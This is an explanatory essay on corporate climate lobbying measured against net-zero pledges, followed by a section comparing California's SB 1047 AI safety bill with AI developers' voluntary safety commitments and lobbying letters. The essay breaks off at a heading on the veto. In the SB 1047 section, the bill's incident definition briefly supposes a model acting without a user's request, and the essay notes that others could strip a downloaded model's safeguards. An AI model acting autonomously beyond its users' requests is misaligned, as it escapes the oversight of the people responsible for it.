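InfluenceMap's *Microsoft In Climate Change* scores the company's direct lobbying 16 points higher than its associations' lobbying. Microsoft's direct lobbying alone would earn a B, in the range for broad support, but including its associations lowers the grade to a B−, in the mixed range. If InfluenceMap still uses the formula from its older guide, the associations' weight in Microsoft's grade, W, must be between about 0.25 and 0.56.

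A gap between two averages doesn't show which policies produced it. Microsoft (2024), the company's review of its trade associations' climate positions, covers groups with very different purposes, including the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large US companies, and Advanced Energy United, which campaigns for clean energy. A score of 63 could reflect many lukewarm associations or a few hostile ones offset by supportive ones.

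Averaging hides most of the difference between Shell and some of its trade associations. InfluenceMap's *Royal Dutch Shell* shows a gap of only 6 points between the company and its associations. But Shell's direct score is 33 points above the score in InfluenceMap's *American Petroleum Institute (API)* and 29 points above the one in its *US Chamber of Commerce*. InfluenceMap's *Biodiversity Policy Engagement Analysis* confirms that Shell belongs to both groups. Its *Shell Resolution Briefing* (April 2024) counted 24 Shell associations whose lobbying was out of line with the 1.5°C goal and another 32 that were partly out of line. With that many memberships, a few hostile associations can have a limited effect on the average even if they do much of the lobbying that matters.

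In 2025 the Chamber asked Congress to repeal a federal fee on methane emissions and supported the repeal of the EPA's rules for power plants. It also backed a flat $250 fee on electric vehicles and urged Congress to overturn the waivers that allowed California's rules for cleaner transport.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with Shell's own statements. The Guardian reported that Shell published a plan committing it to install hundreds of thousands of electric vehicle charging stations on the same day it disclosed that its largest payment to a lobby group the year before had gone to API. More recently, Shell supported EU limits on the greenhouse gas intensity of shipping fuels, according to GreentechLead's *Shell Expands Climate and Energy Transition Lobbying in 2025*.

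However, InfluenceMap's 2024 briefing found that Shell itself appeared to argue for continued oil and gas exploration and production, which conflicts with the IPCC's findings. On that subject, API may be lobbying for what Shell wants rather than contradicting it.

### Is a member responsible for its association's lobbying?

Companies can fairly object that they don't control the associations they join and may have joined for reasons unrelated to climate. Shell's *American Petroleum Institute (API)*, part of the company's 2022 review of its memberships, notes that API is the oil industry's main standard-setting body and represents the industry before regulators and in court. A company that left would lose its say in those standards. Shell argues that it does better to stay and push for change, according to National Sustainability News' *Shell's not so sure*.

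This objection is convincing for an ordinary member of a federation with thousands of members, but much weaker for Shell, which sat on API's board of directors and executive committee at the time of the review. Shell has also said that it lobbies on climate both directly and through associations. A company that counts associations as part of its own strategy can't disclaim responsibility for their positions.

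Board members get a higher tie rating than ordinary members. But the Relationship Score is a weighted average, so the strength of a tie matters only relative to the company's other ties. If a company belongs to a single association that scores 30, its Relationship Score is 30 whether the tie is rated 10 or 1. A weak tie can help such a company only in its overall grade, and only if W still falls as ties get weaker.

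According to InfluenceMap, a company that disagrees with an association can lower its measured tie by saying so in public, but the methodology page doesn't specify by how much. In the earlier example, if public dissent cut the company's tie to association A from 8 to 4, its Relationship Score would rise from 37 to 42.5. Leaving A altogether, as the French oil company Total left API in 2021, would raise the score much more, to 80. The company could also raise its score from 37 to 49 without confronting A, by joining a third association that scores 90, with a tie of 8 and a power of 3.

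Another weakness of the credit for dissent is that a company can earn it while still funding the association. Shell's review found "some misalignment" with API in both 2021 and 2022, and the company kept its seats. Shell had also identified 12 associations, including API and the Chamber, whose positions did not fully match its own, and was paying them between $8 million and $15 million in total. Publishing a disagreement may embarrass an association, but it doesn't reduce its budget. Such reviews are also sometimes incomplete. InfluenceMap's *Shell Disclosure Scorecard* found that Shell had left out significant lobbying by more than three of its associations.

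A company that argues against a position inside an association gets no credit if nobody outside hears about it. Shell says in *Our work with industry associations* that it is committed to advocating policies in line with the Paris Agreement within its associations, and that it gives guidance on this to the managers responsible for those relationships. Those managers may or may not have softened some of API's positions, but Shell's Relationship Score would be the same either way unless API's public lobbying changed.

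A low Relationship Score is therefore good evidence that a company supports groups that oppose climate policy, but it is little help in working out what the company wanted from them. To hold a company responsible for a particular position, an investigator would need to know whether the company had a seat on the body that made the association's decision, what it had said about the same policy under its own name, and whether it objected before the lobbying began or only after someone noticed.

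## From lobbying scores to a measured gap

InfluenceMap combined its lobbying scores with data on companies' climate targets and found in 2023 that 58% of companies were at risk of "net zero greenwash". This is the best-known attempt to measure the gap between pledges and lobbying.

### The calculation

LobbyMap covered about 500 companies at the time. InfluenceMap kept the 293 companies in the Forbes 2000 for which it had data on climate targets and on how often their websites mentioned net zero. It took the targets from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) and from Net Zero Tracker, a database of net-zero pledges.

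A company's rating then depended on whether it had a net-zero or similar target and on its overall letter grade in LobbyMap. Companies with a target were rated at "moderate risk" if their grade was from C to D+ (a combined score of 50 to 65) and at "significant risk" if it was D or lower (a score below 50). A company without a target couldn't be rated at risk, however hard it lobbied against climate policy.

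The two results were 36.5% at moderate risk and 21.5% at significant risk, or 58% in total. Accounts of the study differ on what the 58% is a share of. InfluenceMap's press release, *58% of Top Companies' Climate Commitments Clash with Their Own Corporate Lobbying* (2023), gives it as a share of "the world's largest corporations", while Euronews (2023) reported it as a share of the companies that had targets.

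The study's other figures settle the question. For each type of target, InfluenceMap gives the total number of web pages that mention net zero and the average per company, so dividing one by the other gives the number of companies. Applying the published percentages to those numbers gives this breakdown:

| | No target | Target without SBTi approval | SBTi net-zero target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
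| Companies | 39 | 232 | 22 | 293 |
| Moderate risk | 0 | 102 | 5 | 107 |
| Significant risk | 0 | 60 | 3 | 63 |

The 170 companies at risk are 58% of all 293 and 67% of the 254 that had a target. Euronews used the wrong denominator and understated the problem among companies with targets. The press release used the right one, but it applies a result about 293 companies, many of them heavy emitters, to big business in general.

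The 67% figure is the better measure of the gap between pledges and lobbying, because it is the share of companies with a pledge that failed to lobby in line with it. The 58% figure also depends on how many companies made a pledge. If 20 of the companies at risk had dropped their targets and kept lobbying as before, that figure would have fallen to 51%.

Neither figure shows whether companies with targets lobby differently from companies without them, because InfluenceMap did not report grades for the other 39 separately. The closest comparison is between types of target. Some 36% of companies with an SBTi target were at risk, compared with 70% of those with other targets. The difference is large, but the SBTi group had only 22 companies. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply may also be more likely to seek outside approval for a target and to support climate policy.

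### ExxonMobil, Glencore and Apple

ExxonMobil has a target of net zero by 2050. InfluenceMap gave the company a D−, a combined score between 40 and 45, and an engagement intensity of 53, about twice the level it considers highly active. As evidence, it cited ExxonMobil's 2023 opposition to the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed power plant rules and its 2022 support for expanding US oil and gas production.

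According to The Japan Times (2023), ExxonMobil says its "direct lobbying activities" are in line with limiting warming to below 2°C. InfluenceMap's grade also counts lobbying by trade associations, and InfluenceMap prefers to use 1.5°C pathways, which are stricter. ExxonMobil's claim could therefore be true even if InfluenceMap gives the company a D−.

Glencore, a mining and commodities company with the same 2050 target, also got a D−, with an intensity of 33. It opposed new and existing climate policy in the EU in 2022, and in 2023 it opposed the proposed design of changes to Australia's Safeguard Mechanism, which limits emissions from large industrial sites. The Australian case is more ambiguous, since a company can oppose a policy's design and still want a policy. Glencore said it had compared its activity with InfluenceMap's past assessments and decided not to change its approach to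 lobbying.

Apple, which aims to be carbon neutral across its products and supply chain by 2030, got a B or better, which requires a combined score of at least 75. Among the companies that wrote most about net zero on their websites, only Apple and two European electricity companies, Enel and Iberdrola, reached that level. InfluenceMap gave examples of lobbying for the ten companies it singled out as significant risks but none for these three, so readers have to look up the evidence for Apple's grade in LobbyMap. Keating's *InfluenceMap identifies companies leading on pro-climate lobbying* reports that InfluenceMap also named Apple among 41 leading companies in a separate briefing.

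### Weak targets and strong ones

InfluenceMap's test treats every target on its list of labels as the same pledge, although companies' targets vary enormously in what they require. NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans, examined 24 major companies in 2023 and found that their net-zero pledges committed them, on average, to cutting emissions by just 36%. The institute considers a net-zero target misleading unless it reflects cuts of at least 90–95%. More recently, Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* found that 7% of Forbes 2000 companies have targets that meet minimum integrity standards, although nearly two-thirds have a net-zero target. World Benchmarking Alliance's *From targets to transformation* (2025) found that only 16% of the 1,260 companies it covers had set both near-term and long-term targets for emissions in their supply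 chains.

Ignoring these differences can put companies in the wrong order. Suppose one company has a detailed plan to cut its emissions by 95%, which implies a lobbying score of at least 90, but it scores 68. Another has a vague target that implies a score of about 60, and it scores 62. If the gap is the distance by which a company's actual score falls short of its implied score, the first company's gap is 22 points and the second has none. But under InfluenceMap's rule, only the second company is at risk, because its score is below 65.

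Measuring the gap between a company's pledge and its lobbying would require someone to decide how much support for climate policy the pledge implies, and companies would dispute the answers. InfluenceMap avoids that judgment by holding every company with a target to the same standard, taken from the UN expert group. This makes the measure easier to check, but it mainly shows how many companies fall short of the UN standard, and little about how far any company's lobbying departs from its own pledge.

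The preprint *Red Flags in Green Promises* combines lobbying with companies' disclosures, plans and performance to rate the risk of greenwashing at more than 4,000 companies. LobbyMap covers only about 1,000 companies, so at least three-quarters of the sample can't have a LobbyMap score.

InfluenceMap also counted the web pages on which companies used terms such as "net zero" and "carbon neutral", as a measure of how much they publicize their pledges. The correlation between this count and the lobbying score was 0.11, so one explains only about 1% of the variation in the other. InfluenceMap concluded that many companies use the language of net zero without supporting climate policy. That may well be true, but page counts are weak evidence for it because they also depend on the size of a company's website.

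### Moving the cut-off

InfluenceMap's headline result depends heavily on where it drew the line. The same breakdown gives very different results with other cut-offs:

| Companies count as at risk if they have a target and score | Share of all 293 | Share of the 254 with a target |
|---|---|---|
| below 50 (D or lower) | 22% | 25% |
| below 65 (C or lower) | 58% | 67% |
| below 75 (B− or lower) | 78% | 91% |

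A cutoff of 65 is reasonable because InfluenceMap describes companies just above it as mixed but increasingly supportive. A cutoff of 75 would also be reasonable because the UN group told companies not to lobby against climate action at all. Only 18 of the 254 companies with targets met that stricter standard in their lobbying. Another six had too little evidence for a grade.

Small differences near a line also change a company's category. A score of 64 puts a company at moderate risk, while a score of 66 puts it at no risk. One missing consultation response could move a score that far. A company whose own lobbying scores above the line can also fall below it because of its associations. If it scores 68 on its own lobbying and 54 on its associations', and the associations carry 30% of the weight, its combined score is 63.8, which puts it at moderate risk.

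Engagement intensity doesn't affect a company's risk category. A company that made a few hostile comments and scored 45 is in the significant risk category, as is ExxonMobil. InfluenceMap used intensity to choose its ten case studies, which all scored above 25 on that measure. Each also needed more web pages about net zero than the median company, which had 137, and Chevron qualified with 138.

### Has the gap narrowed?

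European companies' climate lobbying has improved. InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025) covers nearly 200 large companies based in the EU and a few neighboring countries, including the UK. Between 2019 and 2025, the share whose lobbying was fully in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C rose from 3% to 23%, while the share with misaligned lobbying fell from 34% to 13%.

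Their trade associations changed more slowly. InfluenceMap tracked 80 of them, and the aligned share rose from 2% to 12%. It found that associations for heavy industry and transport were still particularly resistant, as were broad business federations such as BusinessEurope.

These figures cover only lobbying, so they don't directly measure the gap. But unless many European companies abandoned their targets over the same period, the gap in Europe has probably narrowed. The size of the change is less certain, because InfluenceMap's benchmarks have changed too.

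There is no comparable evidence of a worldwide improvement. InfluenceMap does not appear to have repeated its 2023 calculation, and its database has since doubled in size, so a new percentage would describe a different group of companies. Pledges have also become more common, so more companies now have a target that their lobbying can conflict with. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2023) counted the 1,000th net-zero target in the Forbes 2000 in November 2023, which is half the list. Two years later, Transparency International reported that nearly two-thirds had one.

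Transparency International also used LobbyMap data to examine 466 companies and trade associations that attended the UN climate summits in 2023 or 2024. Of these, 27% clearly supported policies for moving away from fossil fuels, 41% did not and 32% were ambiguous. Among those that lobbied most actively, 54% opposed such policies. One of the companies was JBS, the world's largest meat supplier, which has pledged to reach net-zero emissions and end deforestation in its supply chains. In 2024 its chief executive opposed the EU's Deforestation Regulation, calling it a trade barrier.

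Opposition was still common in 2024 and 2025 in this group of organizations that chose to attend a climate summit, especially among the most active lobbyists. This is a snapshot, so it can't show a trend.

### Comparing the grades with lobbying money

Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, compared InfluenceMap's grades with a measure based on entirely different evidence, the reports that US law requires companies to file on their federal lobbying. These reports list the issues and the total spending. The data include 288,596 reports by US-listed companies from 2001 to 2025, about 10% of which mention climate issues.

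The researchers divided each report's spending equally among its issues. If a company spent $100,000 on four issues and one was about climate, they counted $25,000 as climate lobbying. Companies don't have to state in these reports which side they are on, so the researchers inferred it from political donations. If a company's executives gave at least 75% of their donations to Republicans over the previous three years, the researchers classed its climate lobbying as opposed to climate policy. If the money went mostly to Democrats, they classed it as supportive. When the executives' donations didn't indicate a side, they used the lobbyists' donations.

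This is a crude way to identify a company's position, since an executive may support Republicans because of taxes. The researchers therefore checked the results against InfluenceMap's grades, using 132 companies graded D to F and 165 graded A to C. Companies that spent more relative to their size on lobbying classed as anti-climate were more likely to have a grade of D or lower, and those that spent more on lobbying classed as pro-climate were less likely to.

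The agreement is good evidence for both measures because their methods have little in common. InfluenceMap's analysts read documents and ignore spending, while Leippold and colleagues followed money and donations. But the agreement only shows that the grades separate supporters from opponents reasonably well on average, and doesn't validate a particular company's grade or the line at 65. The two studies also treat the middle of the scale differently, since a company graded C is pro-climate in one and a moderate greenwash risk in the other.

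In the same paper, the researchers also used a language model to classify what companies had told the disclosure system CDP about their policy work. The model classed 1,073 annual responses as pro-climate and 112 as anti-climate, whereas InfluenceMap's grades split the companies much more evenly. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it supports InfluenceMap's decision not to rely on what companies report about themselves.

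### Does climate lobbying change outcomes?

A gap between pledges and lobbying does more harm if the lobbying works. The best-known estimate of lobbying's effect comes from a study of a single American bill.

The Waxman-Markey bill would have cut US greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, largely through a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits. The House passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate the following year. Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. That was about 14% of all US lobbying spending at the time.

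In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published an estimate of the effect of that money. They first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, and they didn't trust the companies' own statements, so they used a prediction market where people had bet on whether the US would adopt the policy. They took the price of a bet as an estimate of the bill's chances and compared changes in that price with changes in companies' share prices.

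Suppose the bill's chances of passing rose from 40% to 50% and a company's shares fell by 1% more than the wider market would explain. At that rate, a rise from 0% to 100% would cost the company about 10% of its value. Companies that stood to gain or lose more from the bill spent more on lobbying.

Meng and Rode then built a mathematical model in which each company lobbies to protect its own interests. In the model, companies that expected to lose had more influence than those that expected to gain, although the two sides spent comparable sums. Gabbatiss (2019) reported in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that the companies expecting to lose included Marathon Oil, Boeing and Ford. General Electric was among the biggest spenders on the side that expected to gain.

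Overall, the researchers estimated that corporate lobbying reduced the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Some reports describe this as a 13% reduction, but relative to the original 55% it is about 24%. The researchers put the worldwide cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion in climate damage. Multiplying that by 0.13 gives their estimate of the lobbying's social cost, about $60 billion.

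The 13 points are the net effect of lobbying by both sides. If supporters' lobbying helped the bill at all, opponents must have reduced its chances by more than 13 points. Without any lobbying, the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing, so the estimate doesn't mean that lobbying killed it. Meng lists other common explanations for the failure, including the Democrats' loss of their filibuster-proof Senate majority and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

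The result assumes that betting prices reflected what investors believed about the bill, and that no other news moved both the bets and the shares. The method covers only companies listed on the stock market. In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, Meng found that industries entitled to free permits under the bill had higher stock returns. One would expect this if investors had understood what the bill would do, so it offers some reassurance about the method.

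The last step is the weakest because the 13 points come from the model. Nobody could observe what would have happened to Waxman-Markey without lobbying. Meng and Rode also couldn't establish why opponents had more influence. They told Gabbatiss that opponents might have organized better, known more about the policy's consequences or lobbied on related issues, but that they lacked the data to test these explanations.

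The result may not apply to ordinary legislation either, because no other policy attracted as much lobbying money between 2000 and 2016. Heavy spending doesn't prove a large effect. If a bill would cost a company $500 million, lobbying that lowers its chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $2.5 million, even though it hardly affects whether the bill passes.

More recently, Leippold and colleagues found that share prices of companies they classed as anti-climate lobbyists rose around the failure of the Waxman-Markey bill and fell around the announcement of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy. This suggests that these companies lobby against policies that would cost them money. But they didn't later report unexpectedly high earnings, as they might have if their lobbying had won concessions that investors hadn't expected. Either the lobbying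 achieved little or investors had already counted on its success.

If Meng and Rode are right that opponents have more influence, InfluenceMap's scores may understate the effect of mixed lobbying. The scale gives equal weight to support and opposition, so a company that strongly backs one policy and strongly opposes another of equal weight scores 50. But the company's lobbying could do more to block the second policy than to pass the first. Meng and Rode also found that each additional dollar of lobbying had less effect than the last, according to emLab, their project's research group. A company with twice the engagement intensity of another may therefore have less than twice the influence.

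## SB 1047 beside the companies' own safety commitments

Net-zero targets rarely name a policy, so InfluenceMap needed an outside standard to compare them with lobbying. SB 1047 allows a more direct comparison for AI, because it would have required developers to do several things they had already promised. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. He called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

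### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations but cost $60 million to train was therefore exempt. The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

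The bill was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

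Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted copy;
- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut the model down promptly.

The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would shut a model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

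SB 1047 would have required each developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year from 2026, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request.

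Under the bill, a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or labor commissioner about a violation of its safety rules, or punish them for doing so. The bill also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. These protections extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

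The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols.

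### What the August amendments removed

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The center's sister organization co-sponsored the bill.

The most important change limited large penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under the earlier text, the state could seek them from a developer whose protocol fell short, even if nobody had been harmed. The amendments also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have overseen developers, and gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency.

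The final text also omits several other provisions that Anthropic had objected to in July, including uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, references to perjury, and deletion of a model's weights as a remedy. The standard for protocols also became less strict. In June they had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). By August the duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one.

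The final bill was stricter than the June version in one respect, as it would have required audits from 2026 rather than 2028.

### The clauses and the commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The table compares the bill with those commitments and with the safety frameworks in force in summer 2024. It leaves out the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy, which came after the veto.

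| Clause in SB 1047 | Closest existing commitment | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and publish a safety protocol | Seoul: publish a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one | Made the promise binding; added required contents and state access to the full text |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | White House: internal and external red-teaming. Frameworks: test each new generation of models | Made the promise binding; added records that let others repeat the tests |
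| Don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Seoul: don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't stay below the company's thresholds | Made the promise binding; replaced the company's threshold with a legal one |
| Protect the model from theft and misuse | White House: protect model weights | Made the promise binding; added protection against misuse |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | White House: share information about risks with governments and other companies | Made part of the promise binding; added a deadline and a required recipient |
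| Annual independent audit | White House: external red-teaming. Seoul: explain what part outsiders play | Mostly new, since an audit checks the company as well as the model |
| Ability to shut a model down | No direct equivalent | New |
| Whistleblower protection | No direct equivalent | New |
| Customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | No direct equivalent | New |
| Penalties, damages and court orders | None | New |

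Anthropic told lawmakers that SB 1047's protocols were "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had adopted voluntarily. The Assembly committee's analysis likewise concluded that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

Both comparisons correctly describe what developers would have had to do, but the bill would also have changed who decided whether they had done enough. Suppose a company's framework treats a model as too dangerous only if it could guide a complete beginner through making a biological weapon. The company could keep its Seoul promise and still release a model that couldn't do that but would greatly help a trained biologist. Under SB 1047, a court could still have found the risk unreasonable.

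### What each developer told lawmakers

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written but would support it if lawmakers adopted all the amendments it proposed. It wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety protocol but let them decide what the protocol contained. Until a catastrophe occurred or was imminent, the state would enforce little beyond a developer's duty to follow its protocol and be honest about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, and for narrower whistleblower protection.

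After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the bill was about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". He still had concerns about the state's role in audits, the power to seek court orders before any harm, and the reporting deadline. The letter was more favorable than the July one, but it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed the successor bill, SB 53, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047.

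On the same day as Amodei's letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's "focus on ensuring that frontier AI systems are developed and deployed safely". The company's main objection was that frontier models affect national security and US competitiveness, so rules for them should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

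Some news reports gave a different impression of Kwon's argument. Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, reported that OpenAI had said the bill "creates an uncertain legal environment". Kwon did not write that; the closest he came was saying that federal policies could "provide clarity and certainty for AI labs and developers". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) put his economic warning in the headline, although most of his letter is about which level of government should regulate. The same article quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed Board of Frontier Models only to argue that a state shouldn't be in charge of them.

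Kwon also cited OpenAI's White House commitments as part of the federal effort already under way, much as a trade coalition did in a letter published by the technology industry association CCIA (2024). The three bills in Congress that he said OpenAI supported would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and funded AI education. He did not describe any of them as requiring a developer to test a model or publish a protocol.

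Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter in June. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, shared the goal of safe development but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models such as Meta's Llama, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*.

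Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote to lawmakers and the governor's office that same month. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported her argument that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. LAist also quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Reuters attributed a very similar warning to Meta.

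LAist lists Microsoft among the opponents that sent lawmakers long letters, but doesn't report its specific arguments. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, writing on X on August 26 that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it.

Meta and Google wrote their letters in June, when the bill still had the Frontier Model Division and broader penalties, so those letters are weak evidence of what the companies thought of the final text. OpenAI wrote after the amendments and still opposed the bill.

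### Should a state regulate frontier models?

OpenAI argued that the federal government had the expertise to handle weapons risks, and that states would compete with it for scarce specialists. Several members of Congress from California also opposed the bill. OpenAI quoted one of them, Zoe Lofgren, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

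Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, but he told startup founders that he had no confidence it would. He also pointed out that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had predicted an exodus of companies that never happened. In its August letter, Anthropic accepted that these risks might in theory be best handled federally, but it too feared that Congress would not act in time.

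The bill partly met the objection. It would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and it required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. A company that wanted federal rules could have accepted the bill as a stopgap, but it might reasonably have feared that other states would pass their own versions and that Congress would never replace them all.

### Regulating models or their uses

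Critics also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the underlying question as whether to blame the AI or the person who used it.

Anthropic gave the clearest reply in its July letter. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, the manufacturer isn't responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Refusal training works best for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because once anyone can download the weights, other people can train the refusals away.

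Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI told Wiener that the bill's thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP. The annual updates would only partly have solved this, because the state agency could not lower the $100 million minimum as training became cheaper. The bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $90 million until lawmakers changed it.

However, the companies had accepted the same basic approach in their own pledges. The White House commitments also focused on the most powerful models, and under the frameworks, companies test what a model can do before anyone uses it. A signatory could still complain that SB 1047 set its thresholds in the wrong place, but it had less reason to object to the principle of regulating powerful models.

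### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but wanted the bill changed so that it would not harm the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that startups also had a stake, because many of them build on open-weight models they could not afford to train.

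Supporters could answer part of this objection by pointing to the bill's text. The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off copies of Llama on other people's computers. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, and used enough computing power to meet the bill's threshold, would have become the developer of a new model, with their own duties under the bill.

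Meta's worry about being held responsible for other people's changes to its models is harder to dismiss. The bill would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, how others might modify it, and to take reasonable care that the modified versions would not cause critical harm. Once the weights were public, the developer could not withdraw them to correct a mistake.

The final text was also unclear about cheap modifications. It defined a "derivative" to include fine-tuned copies that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that definition excludes a copy whose safeguards someone removed for $10,000, the kind of change that both critics and supporters worried about. This was probably a drafting error, but Meta's lawyers could not have known how a court would read the definition.

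### Liability before harm

Anthropic based its case against early enforcement on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing its safety framework, the industry's first such policy, and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company reasoned that a new state office might well do worse and lock everyone into poor practices.

The August amendments addressed most of this objection by removing penalties for paperwork failures that hurt nobody. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm had occurred. Anthropic called this power "a vector for overreach", but without it the state would have had few ways to stop a dangerous release in advance.

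Some opponents made claims the bill's text did not support. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. The earlier draft made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, not to fail to foresee misuse, and the final bill had no perjury clause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that sponsored the bill, said companies were afraid because "liability is alien to tech", according to an article carried by LAist.

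### Why supporters wanted more than promises

Wiener's main argument for a law was that voluntary commitments depend on whoever is in charge. He told legislators that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had seen this kind of pressure. He told the news site CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. SB 1047, he said, would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. It is doubtful that the bill would have prevented it. In June 2024 the Assembly committee described the models the bill targeted as "not yet known to exist", so a model from 2022 would have been too small for its release rules. The whistleblower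 clause did apply to smaller models, but only if an employee had reason to fear critical harm.

His broader point, that companies shouldn't be "trusted to follow their own procedures", doesn't depend on that case. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported on a letter in which Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, also criticized the company's opposition. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. They were a small share of the companies' staff, but their appeal shows that people inside the companies disagreed about the bill even when their company took a single official position.

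### The veto

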